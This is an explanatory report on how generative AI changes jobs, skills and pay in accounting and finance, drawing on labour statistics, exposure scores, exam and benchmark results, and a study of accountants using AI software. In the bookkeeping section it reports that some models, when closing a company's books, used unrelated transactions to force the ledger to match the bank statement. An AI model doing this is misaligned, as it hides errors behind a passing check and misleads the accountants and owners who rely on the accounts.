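# How generative AI affects jobs, skills and graduate pay in accounting and finance

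## How accounting and finance work is organised, and how technology changes demand for it

Accounting is the work of recording, checking and reporting what an organisation earns, spends, owns and owes. Finance is the work of raising, lending and investing money. People in both fields spend much of the day working with documents such as invoices, tax rules, company filings and spreadsheets, and much of what they produce is figures and text. Generative AI, software that produces text, figures or code on request, became widely available after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, employers and students have had reason to ask whether firms will need fewer accountants and analysts, and whether a degree in either subject has already lost value because of AI. The answer depends on what the software can do, who does the work now, and how customers respond when the work gets cheaper.

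### The occupations

Six occupations, with about 4.2 million US jobs in total, make up the core of accounting and finance. Bookkeeping clerks enter bills and receipts into accounting software, assign each to an account and look for differences between sets of records. New clerks typically need some college education but no degree, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job profile *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

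Accountants turn those records into financial statements, budgets and tax returns. Auditors examine statements that others have prepared. External auditors work for an outside firm, while internal auditors work for the organisation itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* treats accountants and auditors as one occupation, which includes tax accountants. The bureau's separate profile, *Tax Examiners and Collectors, and Revenue Agents*, covers government staff who review tax returns and collect taxes owed.

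In finance, analysts study company accounts and economic trends, build forecasts and recommend investments, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts*. Advisers do similar work for households, but they spend far more time in meetings and do a good deal of selling. The Bureau's *Personal Financial Advisors* includes persuasion among the skills of the job. Loan officers collect and verify an applicant's financial information and decide whether to lend, according to the Bureau's *Loan Officers*.

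The table shows the Bureau's figures. Job counts are for 2025, except those for accountants and tax staff, which are for 2024. Each projection covers the ten years from the date of the count.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | $50,670 | −6% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 | $83,680 | +5% |
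| Government tax staff | 57,600 | $62,370 | −2% |
| Financial analysts | 443,100 | $103,570 | +7% |
| Personal financial advisers | 299,400 | $105,070 | +1% |
| Loan officers | 283,000 | $76,690 | +1% |
| All US occupations | 170.3 million | $50,980 | +3.5% |

The median bookkeeper earns almost exactly what the median American worker earns, and the median accountant earns about two thirds more. Pay among accountants and auditors varies widely. In 2025, the lowest-paid tenth made $56,020 or less and the highest-paid tenth made $144,090 or more, according to *National Wages*, a page of the occupations database O*NET OnLine.

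The last column is less reliable than the others. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. It adjusts for AI in particular occupations only where it finds convincing evidence, and it has no data on how AI's productivity gains differ between industries. So the projected growth in accounting jobs is poor evidence that AI won't displace accountants, and the projected fall in bookkeeping jobs mostly continues a decline that ordinary software started.

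### Careers and the staffing pyramid

Accountants usually start with a bachelor's degree in accounting or a related subject. Some graduates then earn the certified public accountant (CPA) licence, which US accountants need to sign audits. Candidates must pass a national exam and meet their state's requirements. As of August 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, these included 150 semester hours of college coursework, 30 more than an ordinary four-year degree, though a few states accepted years of experience in place of a degree. Bookkeepers can sometimes move into junior accounting posts by gaining more experience and education.

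Many graduates start in public accounting, at firms that sell audit, tax and advisory work to clients. The largest are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. A beginner may rise to senior, then to manager and perhaps to partner. Many leave along the way for the finance department of a company in another industry, where they may rise to controller or chief financial officer. Fewer people move in the other direction, so public accounting firms train many people who later work elsewhere.

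Finance has no single licence equivalent to the CPA. Future analysts take a degree, often do an internship, and then get a first job. Most securities licences require an employer to sponsor the candidate, so people get them after they are hired. Successful analysts may go on to manage a portfolio or a fund. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, new advisers work under senior advisers for more than a year, learning how to build a portfolio and, just as important for their income, a list of clients.

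Accounting and finance firms tend to arrange their staff as a pyramid. On an audit, juniors compare a sample of invoices with the ledger, confirm bank balances and write up what they find. A senior reviews their files, a manager reviews the senior's work and deals with the client, and one partner signs the opinion and takes responsibility for it. Investment banks work in much the same way. First-year analysts build the spreadsheet and the slides, and the people above them correct both and talk to the client. This structure is profitable because a firm can charge clients more for a junior's time than it costs, and can spread a partner's scarce judgement over many projects.

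Junior work also trains people for senior jobs. University courses can teach codified knowledge, the kind found in books and accounting standards. Tacit knowledge, such as the sense that a client's figures are wrong before one can say why, comes from preparing and correcting many files. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Managers*, employers typically want financial managers, whose median pay was $166,570 in 2025, to have five or more years of experience in a job such as accountant or financial analyst. A firm that stops hiring juniors this year therefore saves money now but may have too few people to promote around 2031.

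### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a very large body of text, first to predict how a passage continues and then to follow instructions. It generates its output piece by piece, and can answer questions about a lease, draft a memo, work through a calculation or write code. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. The model proposes a step, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. To close a month's books, an agent might fetch the bank statement, match payments to ledger entries, list those without a match, draft correcting entries and pass everything to an accountant for approval. Banks had used other kinds of machine learning for credit scoring and fraud detection for decades, as Sisodia notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills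 Shift* (2026). Those systems worked mostly on tables of numbers, while language models also handle the filings, emails and meeting notes that analysts use every day.

### Automation, complementary use and new tasks

Technology can automate a task, doing it in place of the worker, or complement the worker by helping with the task, which can make the worker more valuable to the employer. Loan officers' work involves both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that at most lenders, underwriting software produces a recommendation from the applicant's finances, and the loan officer weighs it against the rest of the file before deciding. For a simple consumer loan, the software may do all the underwriting, leaving the officer to guide the customer through the process.

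Whether a tool automates or complements work often depends on whose job is being considered. Morgan Stanley's Debrief, which Sisodia describes, turns an adviser's client meeting into notes, a list of actions and a draft email. This helps the adviser but replaces the work of an assistant who used to write the notes. Employers also decide how far to hand decisions over to AI, and financial firms had not gone far by 2024. In a survey of these firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Sisodia cites, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the 2% is best read as a starting point.

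Technology can also create new tasks. Information technology auditors, who check the controls on a company's computer systems, have work only because companies moved their books onto computers. Economists, following Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, call this reinstatement and contrast it with displacement, the loss of work to machines. *Technological Investment and Accounting* (Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, 2024) applies the distinction to accounting. Software that tracks unpaid invoices or completes simple tax returns displaces people, while software that lets an accountant analyse a client's data faster and sell advice based on it makes that accountant's time more valuable. But people who lose their old tasks gain little from the new ones if those require quite different training.

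Friedman and colleagues then examined which effect had been larger for graduates, using US census data on workers' earnings and college majors from 2009 to 2019 and figures on each industry's software spending. When an industry's software investment rose by 11%, a typical year's growth, its employment of accounting majors rose by 0.8%, compared with 2.4% for finance majors and 1.7% for other business majors. As software spending rose, pay increased for accounting graduates with a technology-related minor but fell for the oldest quarter of accounting graduates. All this happened before language models were in use, and software spending is only a rough measure of how firms used the software. Still, the results suggest that technology can affect groups of graduates differently, even within the same field.

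### From productivity to jobs: a worked example

If AI lets each accountant produce 20% more, firms will need fewer accountants to do the same amount of work. But if accounting gets cheaper, customers may buy more of it. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

Take the simplest case, in which labour is the only cost, the price follows cost all the way down, and the elasticity is the same at every price. Write *g* for the productivity gain and *e* for the elasticity. Output per worker goes up by the factor (1 + *g*), so the cost of each unit, and with it the price, falls to 1/(1 + *g*) of what it was. Customers respond by buying (1 + *g*)^*e* times as much. The number of workers is total output divided by output per worker, which gives:

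change in employment = (1 + *g*)^*e* ÷ (1 + *g*) = (1 + *g*)^(*e* − 1)

If productivity rises by 20%, the price drops by about 17%. At a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, customers buy roughly 10% more, which is too little to keep everyone busy. Employment changes by a factor of 1.2^(−0.5), or 0.91, so a firm with 100 staff shrinks to 91. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 31% more, the factor is 1.2^0.5, or 1.10, and the same firm grows to 110. At an elasticity of exactly 1, headcount stays the same. Whether the same productivity gain cuts or adds jobs therefore depends entirely on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

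The elasticity of demand probably varies a good deal within accounting and finance. A listed company has to buy an audit every year and will not buy a second because the price falls, but a household that has never paid for financial planning might do so at half the price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics judges how demand will respond, rather than measuring elasticity, when it projects employment. It projects fewer bookkeepers because it expects the same amount of work to take fewer people. It expects software to take over routine tasks for accountants too, but thinks that analysis and advice will fill the time and that overall demand for accountants will hold up.

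The formula omits several things, some of which change whether employment rises or falls. It treats labour as the only cost. If wages are half of an accounting firm's costs and its other costs don't change, a 20% productivity gain lowers the price by only 8%, and at an elasticity of 1.5 employment falls by about 5% instead of rising by 10%. The formula also assumes that firms pass savings on to clients. A firm that keeps its fees the same and takes the saving as profit sells no more than before, and needs 17% fewer staff whatever the elasticity. However, demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as new regulation or a growing economy, and reinstatement adds work that the formula does not count. Accounting has also had a long shortage of staff, so a firm that could not fill its vacancies may use the gain to catch up and dismiss nobody.

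The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its projections that the economy will be at full employment at the end of the decade. If productivity rises at the same rate in every industry, its method therefore projects higher output and unchanged employment. The effect of AI on accountants as a group depends partly on whether it speeds up accounting more than other work.

The formula's most important limitation for graduates is that it treats all workers as interchangeable, although juniors and seniors in a pyramid do different work. For example, an office might have twelve juniors who together prepare 120 files a week and four seniors who review 30 each. If AI makes the juniors 20% faster but doesn't help the seniors, the office can prepare 144 files but still review only 120. It then needs only ten juniors, unless it has more clients to serve, in which case it needs a fifth senior before anyone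 else. Sisodia sees the same two possibilities in banks, which may run smaller junior teams or keep the teams and ask for more and deeper work, and treats the net effect on employment as an open question.

Employers can also shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone. The Bureau expects the number of bookkeeping jobs to fall by 85,600 over ten years, but it also expects about 144,100 openings in the occupation every year as people retire or move on. Leaving about one in seventeen of those openings unfilled would produce the whole decline. Where newcomers usually enter through such openings, they bear the cut, and layoff counts will not include it.

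### How to tell whether AI is the cause

Even if the number of jobs falls, researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they can't directly tell whether AI caused the fall. Instead, they most often use a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares how two groups changed over the same period, one that the supposed cause affected strongly and one that it barely affected.

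A hypothetical country has 1,000 junior accountants and 1,000 junior physiotherapists in 2022, and 900 accountants and 960 physiotherapists in 2025. The number of accountants has fallen 10%. The number of physiotherapists, whose work language models barely affect, has fallen 4%, perhaps because the whole economy slowed. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of AI on accountants, a fall of 6 percentage points.

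That estimate is good only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Earlier data can help test this. Suppose the number of junior accountants fell from 1,064 in 2019 to 1,000 in 2022, a drop of 6% before the technology arrived, while the number of junior physiotherapists stayed at 1,000. A gap that was already widening before the supposed cause is called a pre-trend. This one is large enough to account for the whole of the later 6 points, so the right estimate of AI's effect may be zero.

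Even with a clean history, another change may have arrived at about the same time and affected the same jobs (a confounder). Higher interest rates are an obvious candidate, since they reduce mergers and lending and so the need for people who work on them. One remedy is to add a third comparison, known as a triple difference. Friedman and colleagues used this method in their study of earlier software, in effect comparing the pay of accounting and finance majors within the same industry and year. A recession or boom that moves pay for both groups does not distort this comparison. Finance majors' pay still rose with software spending, while accounting majors' pay fell slightly. However, the method cannot remove the effect of anything that hurt accounting graduates in particular and happened to grow along with software spending.

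Figures in the news seldom have even the safeguards of the first comparison. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up substantially, not a forecast of job losses. The agency has since sorted occupations into four exposure groups in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The gap of one percentage point is real, but customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople led the losses. The total also includes the exposed jobs, and a single year's change cannot show whether the gap existed before ChatGPT.

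### The argument in six premises

The claim that AI has made accounting and finance degrees worth less is really the end of a chain of reasoning. Written out, the chain has six premises:

1. Language models and agents can do the tasks that accountants and finance staff do.
2. Using them raises output per worker.
3. Demand for the services does not grow enough to absorb the gain, so employers need fewer people.
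4. The cut falls on beginners.
5. The skills that beginners bring, and the degrees that certify them, lose value.
6. AI is the cause of all this, and not something else that happened at about the same time.

People who argue about this subject often have evidence for one premise and treat it as support for the others. A model's passing an accounting exam is relevant to the first premise, but it is relevant to the second only if firms can use the model on real files without spending the saved hours checking its work. The third premise concerns elasticity. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%.

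However, the fourth premise could be true even if the third is false. Demand may grow enough to keep total employment steady while a firm hires more reviewers and fewer beginners, as in the office with the four seniors. The fifth premise could also be false even if the fourth is true. The juniors who do get hired may earn more if they supervise software and produce more, and a licence that the law requires for signing audits keeps some of its value however the work is done. Pay and the number of jobs therefore need separate evidence.

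The sixth premise is about what caused the changes, and the data could appear to support the first five even if the sixth were false. Junior hiring in accounting might fall because interest rates rose or because firms moved the work to cheaper countries, in the same years that language models were becoming able to do it. The cause matters to a student choosing a degree, even if the jobs have already gone, because hiring that fell when interest rates rose can recover when they come down, whereas a language model that can prepare the files will still be available.

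## Which accounting and finance tasks language models can do

Researchers have used two methods to test whether language models can do accounting and finance work. Some rate the tasks that make up each job and combine the ratings into a score. Others give the models professional exams, company filings or accounting records to work on and mark the results. The ratings cover almost every occupation but depend on judgement, while the tests measure real performance on a much narrower range of work.

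### How an exposure score works

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, devised the scale that many later studies use. They took the 19,265 tasks in the O*NET database and had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering its quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task gets one of three values:

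- 1 if a chat model alone could halve the time (direct exposure)
- 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model (indirect exposure)
- 0 if neither would halve the time, or if the work would get worse

The half weight allows for the cost of building and installing the extra software. An occupation's score is then:

exposure = (direct tasks + 0.5 × indirect tasks) ÷ all tasks

If a job has 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed, 8 are indirectly exposed and 6 are not exposed, its score is (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.5. Each indirectly exposed task counts as half. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound that counts only directly exposed tasks, here 0.3, and an upper bound that counts both kinds in full, here 0.7.

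If all 20 tasks take equally long, and AI with the extra software exactly halves the time for the 14 exposed ones, the whole job takes 35% less time. Without the extra software, the saving is 15%. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that AI can do half the job or save half the time.

By GPT-4's ratings, accountants and auditors score 100% on the upper bound, which means that suitable software could at least halve the time for every task on their list. GPT-4 gave the same score to 85 other occupations, including climate change policy analysts. The human raters put only 15 occupations at 100%, among them tax preparers and financial quantitative analysts.

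The score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues count core tasks double in many of their calculations. Suppose half of the 20 tasks in the example are core. If all six directly exposed tasks and four of the indirectly exposed ones are core, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If those ten tasks are supplemental instead, it falls to 0.4.

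Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are rough. Their human raters knew language models well, but most had no experience of the occupations they rated. On the half-weight scale, people and GPT-4 agreed about two thirds of the time. They tended to disagree about tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, and tasks that older technology can already do. Both kinds are common in accounting. For instance, tax software already completes simple returns, so a rater has to decide whether a language model would save any more time.

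The ratings also describe the technology of early 2023. A newer index, *The Delegation Divide* (2026), rates how much of a task an AI agent could carry out as of October 2026, up to the point where a person only assigns the work and accepts the result. It separately records whether law, licensing or professional liability requires a human to do the task or sign it. Another, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), breaks each task into subtasks and rates the whole by the ones that take up most of the worker's time. This could considerably change the rating of a bank reconciliation. If software matches 500 payments in a minute but the clerk then spends the afternoon chasing three missing invoices, the rating is based on chasing the invoices.

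### Where accounting and finance jobs fall

Studies of employment usually sort occupations into quintiles, from least to most exposed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this using GPT-4's half-weight scores. Accountants, bookkeeping clerks, loan officers, bank tellers, billing clerks and debt collectors are in the top quintile. Financial analysts, financial managers, controllers and personal financial advisers are in the fourth. For comparison, registered nurses are in the third, waiters in the second and warehouse labourers in the lowest.

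Falling in the top quintile rather than the fourth is weak evidence that an occupation is more exposed. Investment fund managers are in the top quintile, while the financial analysts who do research for them are in the fourth, and Eloundou and colleagues list fund managers among the occupations whose scores varied most. Accounting and financial analysis are both clearly among the more exposed fields, but the scores are too coarse to show that accounting is the riskier choice.

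Eisfeldt and Schubert (2024), in *AI and Finance*, looked more closely at finance, using the same three levels of exposure and a language model to do the rating. Weighted by employment, the average US occupation scored 0.27. Health care occupations scored 0.18 and computer occupations 0.62, while finance occupations, among which they count accountants, scored almost twice the average. Their ratings for loan officers show how one job divides:

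| Loan officer's task | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute payment schedules | Direct | The model can do the arithmetic or write code for it |
| Contact applicants about questions and paperwork | Direct | The model can write and answer emails |
| Analyse an applicant's finances and credit | Indirect | The model needs access to current records |
| Explain the loans on offer | Indirect | The model needs up-to-date product information |
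| Approve loans within set limits | None | Someone with authority has to decide |
| Meet applicants | None | The task calls for a person |

On these six tasks alone, a loan officer would score 0.5. Ordinary underwriting software can already approve simple loans, so the "none" rating for approvals means only that a language model adds little.

Overall exposure scores differ only modestly among the large finance occupations. The differences grow when Eisfeldt and Schubert count only core tasks, with accountants, auditors and insurance underwriters scoring higher than financial managers, loan officers and financial advisers. An adviser may use a model to write up a meeting or compare two funds, but the central part of the job is persuading a nervous client to stay invested, and the ratings are based on the assumption that this takes a person. An auditor's central tasks include examining records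 and writing up findings, which are much closer to what a language model does.

Jobs built on client contact score lower on core exposure mainly because reading and analysis, which language models do well, are not the main part of the work. Eisfeldt and Schubert also found that finance occupations relying more on interpersonal skills, such as coaching subordinates and managing relationships, had lower exposure overall. This helps explain why better-paid occupations are less exposed within finance, even though they are more exposed across the whole economy. Almost every finance job requires analysis, so analytical skill does little to distinguish the best-paid jobs from the rest.

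The assumption about clients could prove wrong. A household that will not pay for an adviser may be happy to discuss its pension with a chatbot. The ratings cannot capture this because they reflect how the work was organised when O*NET wrote its list of tasks.

### What people actually use the models for

Another kind of measure is based on records of how people use language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies samples of its users' conversations by the O*NET task they resemble and publishes the results as the Anthropic Economic Index. In March 2026 it used these data to build a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough in their work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that helps a person do the task gets half. An occupation's score weights each task by the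 share of working time it takes.

Suppose an analyst spends 40% of the week on tasks that users hand over to the model entirely, and 20% on tasks where they work alongside it. Observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5. This equals the score in the earlier example, but it describes current use rather than what might be possible.

Theoretical and observed exposure can differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic put theoretical exposure at 94% of tasks and observed exposure at 33%. Theoretical exposure was 90% in office and administrative jobs, which include bookkeeping clerks and tellers. Financial analysts were among the most exposed occupations by observed use, but were only in the fourth quintile of theoretical exposure.

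Brynjolfsson and colleagues give accountants and auditors as an example of the occupations where using language models for automation is most common, both in data released in March 2025 and in releases from September 2025 to April 2026. The Economic Index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over the whole task, such as turning a list of transactions into a categorised ledger, or only passes error messages back until the result works. It counts a conversation as complementary use if the user revises a draft together with the model, has it check finished work or asks it to explain something, such as why a lease belongs on the balance sheet.

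This evidence has two weaknesses. It covers only one company's products, so it misses an accountant who uses a rival's assistant inside a spreadsheet. It also classifies the task but not the user's occupation. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Some of those users were probably accountants, but many must have been people doing their own returns. Those people's conversations still matter to the profession, since some of them might otherwise have paid a preparer, but they do not show that accountants are automating their own jobs.

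Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more work to it than people who chat with it. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed an automation pattern, compared with about 50% of use on its Claude.ai website. However, *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which studied AI agent configuration files on the software-sharing site GitHub, found that the occupations with the most technical potential to automate their work were not the ones doing it.

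### Exams

In 2023 the accounting researcher Marc Eulerich and colleagues tested ChatGPT on questions from the CPA exam and three other professional certification exams. GPT-3.5 averaged 53.1% and passed none of them. GPT-4, given ten worked examples and tools such as a calculator, averaged 85.1% and passed every section.

Language models have also improved on the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, a three-level series for investment professionals. A 2023 study led by researchers at J.P. Morgan found that the original ChatGPT would have failed mock versions of the first two levels, while GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing if given examples or told to reason step by step. By the end of 2025, most of the leading models tested in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* passed mock versions of all three levels, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first. With so little room for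 improvement, exams are no longer a good way to compare the best models.

These results are strong evidence that models have the codified knowledge that universities teach and licensing bodies examine, but weaker evidence that they can do the job. An exam question supplies every fact needed to answer it, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. At work, the contract may be missing or the client may have sent last year's version, and someone has to notice the problem. Regulators don't consider the CPA exam alone enough to qualify a person, either.

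### Bookkeeping, research and work samples

Closing the books is a better test of how errors build up. In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software company, had several models close the books of a real software business month after month, using its financial records, and compared the results with an accountant's. The best models' results were close to the accountant's in the first months but diverged later, as early mistakes carried forward into each new balance. When the ledger and the bank statement disagreed, some models used unrelated transactions to make the totals match.

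A good monthly score can be misleading because the chance of at least one error grows with each month. If an agent has a 95% chance of closing any one month correctly, and the months are independent, it has about a 54% chance of completing a year without an error. At 99% a month, the chance is 89%. Errors matter more in real books than this calculation suggests, because an uncorrected error in January is still in the balances in December. However, people make such errors too, and firms employ reviewers to catch them.

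The accounting models of 2025 are now well behind the best available. The standard for October 2026 in *The Delegation Divide* is an agent that can use a computer, run code and work alone on jobs that take a person several hours. Because agents can work alone for longer, the early bookkeeping failures are less useful for predicting future performance. A year's accounts still need to be checked as a whole, since a series of reasonable entries can add up to the wrong profit.

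In 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI and its partners published the Finance Agent Benchmark, which tests models on 537 questions of the kind a financial analyst might research. The models were given a search engine and access to US company filings. OpenAI's o3 did best, answering 46.8% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $3.79 each. These scores are out of date, since several generations of stronger models have followed. The benchmark also uses public filings and set questions with known answers, while an analyst at a bank often has to work out which questions are worth asking and get figures that a company has not published.

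Work samples come closer to finished professional work. OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors, financial managers, analysts and personal financial advisers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same field compared a model's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. AI matched or beat the professionals nearly half of the time in the original study, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time.

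That is probably the best general evidence for the first premise, because the judges assessed the kind of document a client or manager would receive. But the tasks came with full instructions and the files needed to complete them. Junior auditors spend much of their time getting to that point, finding out who has the file and why two versions of it differ. Document-based tests also barely cover some parts of finance. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), which links areas of a financial business to general work activities, matches sales with building relationships, influencing people and settling conflicts. A good score on reading annual reports is weak evidence that a model can do any of those.

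A well-known 2024 working paper from the University of Chicago claimed that GPT-4 could beat human analysts at predicting the direction of a company's earnings from its financial statements. According to Sisodia, its authors withdrew it after one of them reported inconsistencies in replicating the findings. Articles that cite the paper as proof that AI outperforms analysts therefore need another source. The withdrawal does not show that models are bad at the task, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4.

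### Who may sign the work

Exams and benchmarks also leave out responsibility for the work. Even if an agent prepares a flawless audit file, the partner must check enough of it to be willing to sign, which reduces the time saved.

Backman and Makridis (2026), in *Capable but Not Deployable*, tried to measure how much such requirements reduce exposure in finance. Eight leading models scored 2,199 tasks in 99 finance and insurance occupations, first on technical feasibility alone and then with information about the industry and the regulations that apply. Scores fell by about a fifth on average, which would lower an exposure of 0.5 to 0.4. The drop was largest for regulated jobs that involve advising clients or dealing with credit, and smallest for marketing, software and support roles.

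These scores are only the models' estimates of what a bank could deploy, and they varied more between models once the regulations were included. Still, the results are consistent with Eisfeldt and Schubert's. The personal side of their work partly protects advisers and lenders, as do the rules about who must approve it. Regulation reduced exposure by only a fifth, so it is unlikely to keep language models out of finance on its own.

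### Why high exposure does not entail job loss

The tests indicate that current models, given complete documents and clear instructions, can do a large share of the written and analytical tasks in accounting and finance. An exposure score cannot show whether employers will then need fewer people, because Eloundou and colleagues designed it to cover both tasks that AI takes over and tasks that it helps workers do. The Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats it as uncertain whether higher exposure will lead to AI taking over tasks or helping workers do them.

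Anthropic's March 2026 study reviews three of the reasons economists have suggested why two jobs with the same exposure score might fare differently. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that where tasks depend closely on one another, employment may change only once AI can do all of them. For example, if an AI agent prepares 19 of the 20 schedules in an audit file, the firm still needs an auditor for the last one, and the auditor may do it better with more time. Menaka Hampole and colleagues find that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but the effect is weaker when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

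David Autor and Neil Thompson look at how much expertise the remaining tasks require, which can differ between two accountants with the same exposure score, such as 0.5. If software takes over an accountant's data entry, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay may rise even if there are fewer jobs. Pay may fall if software takes over the difficult tax analysis and leaves the accountant to collect documents, because more people can do that work.

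Earlier predictions of job losses based on lists of tasks also give reason for caution. Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. The estimate identified work that could move abroad, but whether it moved also depended on costs, customers and how firms organised themselves. Similarly, employers do not use AI for every task it could do.

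## What happens to output and quality when accountants and finance staff use AI

Exposure ratings and benchmarks describe what a model could do. Testing the second premise, that people who use a model get more done, requires evidence from people at work, and there is much less of that. The fullest study of accountants is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. Several trade publications have repeated its most striking figure, that accountants who use AI support 55% more clients a week.

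### Choi and Xie's study of accountants

Choi and Xie used two sets of data. The first is a survey of 277 accountants, which they ran in November 2024 and March 2025. Nine of the 277 worked for the study's partner firm and almost all the others used its software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length. Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs* reports that the accountants described three consecutive working weeks, including the clients they saw, the hours they billed and the time they spent on each kind of task.

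The second set contains the bookkeeping records of 79 small and mid-sized companies, with more than 200,000 transactions. The partner firm's software uses language models to propose an account for each transaction, such as travel for a card payment to an airline. It also drafts other entries and matches the books to the bank statement. An accountant can accept or change each suggestion.

The table shows where the main findings come from. The last column gives one way each difference could arise even if the software had no effect.

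| Finding for AI users | Where it comes from | What selection could do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% more clients supported in a week | Survey, users against non-users | Accountants with many simple clients may take up AI first |
| 21% more billable hours | Survey, users against non-users | Users may have busier practices or work longer weeks |
| 8.5 percentage points less of the week on data entry | Survey, heavy users against others | People who already do more advisory work have less data to enter |
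| 12% more accounts in use in the ledger | Company records | Growing companies may adopt AI and expand their ledgers at the same time |
| Books closed 7.5 days sooner | Users against non-users, apparently in the company records | Well-run accounting teams may both close early and adopt AI early |

The 55% figure refers to the clients an accountant deals with in a week, not the total number they have. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports no significant difference between users and non-users in the number of unique clients they had overall. An accountant who still has 20 clients might deal with 12 of them in a week instead of 8, which could mean better service.

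The time saved on data entry can't explain the 55% gap in clients supported either. The 8.5 points come to about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, enough for an accountant to do about 9% more of other, similar work. Users also billed 21% more hours, but they still supported about 28% more clients per hour billed. Perhaps AI sped up other tasks too, or users spent less time on each client. Selection could account for much of the rest.

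Closing time is counted in calendar days, and the hours of work may have fallen by much less. Accountants in the sample took 21.6 days, on average, to close a month's books. Closing 7.5 days sooner cuts that to about 14. A manager would then see June's results in mid-July instead of a week later, which is useful even if the accountant worked just as many hours.

A more detailed ledger is also an imperfect measure of quality. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. An owner can learn more from those figures if the entries are classified correctly. But with more accounts there are also more ways to misclassify an entry, and the number of accounts does not show how often that happens.

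Random assignment would have dealt with most of the selection problems. In November 2024, Choi and Xie registered the project behind *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (2024) as a randomised controlled trial. They planned to use a coin flip to decide which 50 accountants would get the software and which 50 would go without, and to survey another 200. In April 2025 they revised the registration to rely on the partner firm's data instead. They also added a separate experiment with about 300 accountants, partly because the accounting firms in the main study had chosen whether to use AI. The revised entry still listed the coin flip, but the headline figures do not come from a trial.

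In an early outline, Choi and Xie also planned to use the software's staggered rollout to compare firms that had just received it with firms still waiting. That is more persuasive than comparing users with non-users, as long as firms did not choose when they received it. However, the passages the blog post quotes present the ledger and closing figures only as correlations with AI use.

In a pilot of their experiment, Choi and Xie gave AI to randomly chosen participants, who categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. In a later version of the paper, AI again improved accuracy on average, but people were more likely to make errors when they relied on AI recommendations that lacked a consensus. The experiment is the study's best evidence that AI itself improves the work, though it covers a narrow part of bookkeeping.

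### When the software is unsure

The partner firm's software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. According to Murray, experienced accountants tend to step in when the score is low, while juniors more often accept the suggestion anyway. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize the AI's suggestions", and that both habits lead to smaller gains.

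A good confidence score lets a reviewer find most of the mistakes without checking everything. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested a machine-learning model on the bank transactions of a small business that it had not seen in training. The model categorised about 73% of transactions correctly overall, and about 89% in the half where it was most confident. For 1,000 transactions, that implies about 265 errors, with only 57 in the confident half. An accountant who checked the other 500 and corrected every mistake would remove nearly four fifths of the errors and raise accuracy from about 73% to about 94%.

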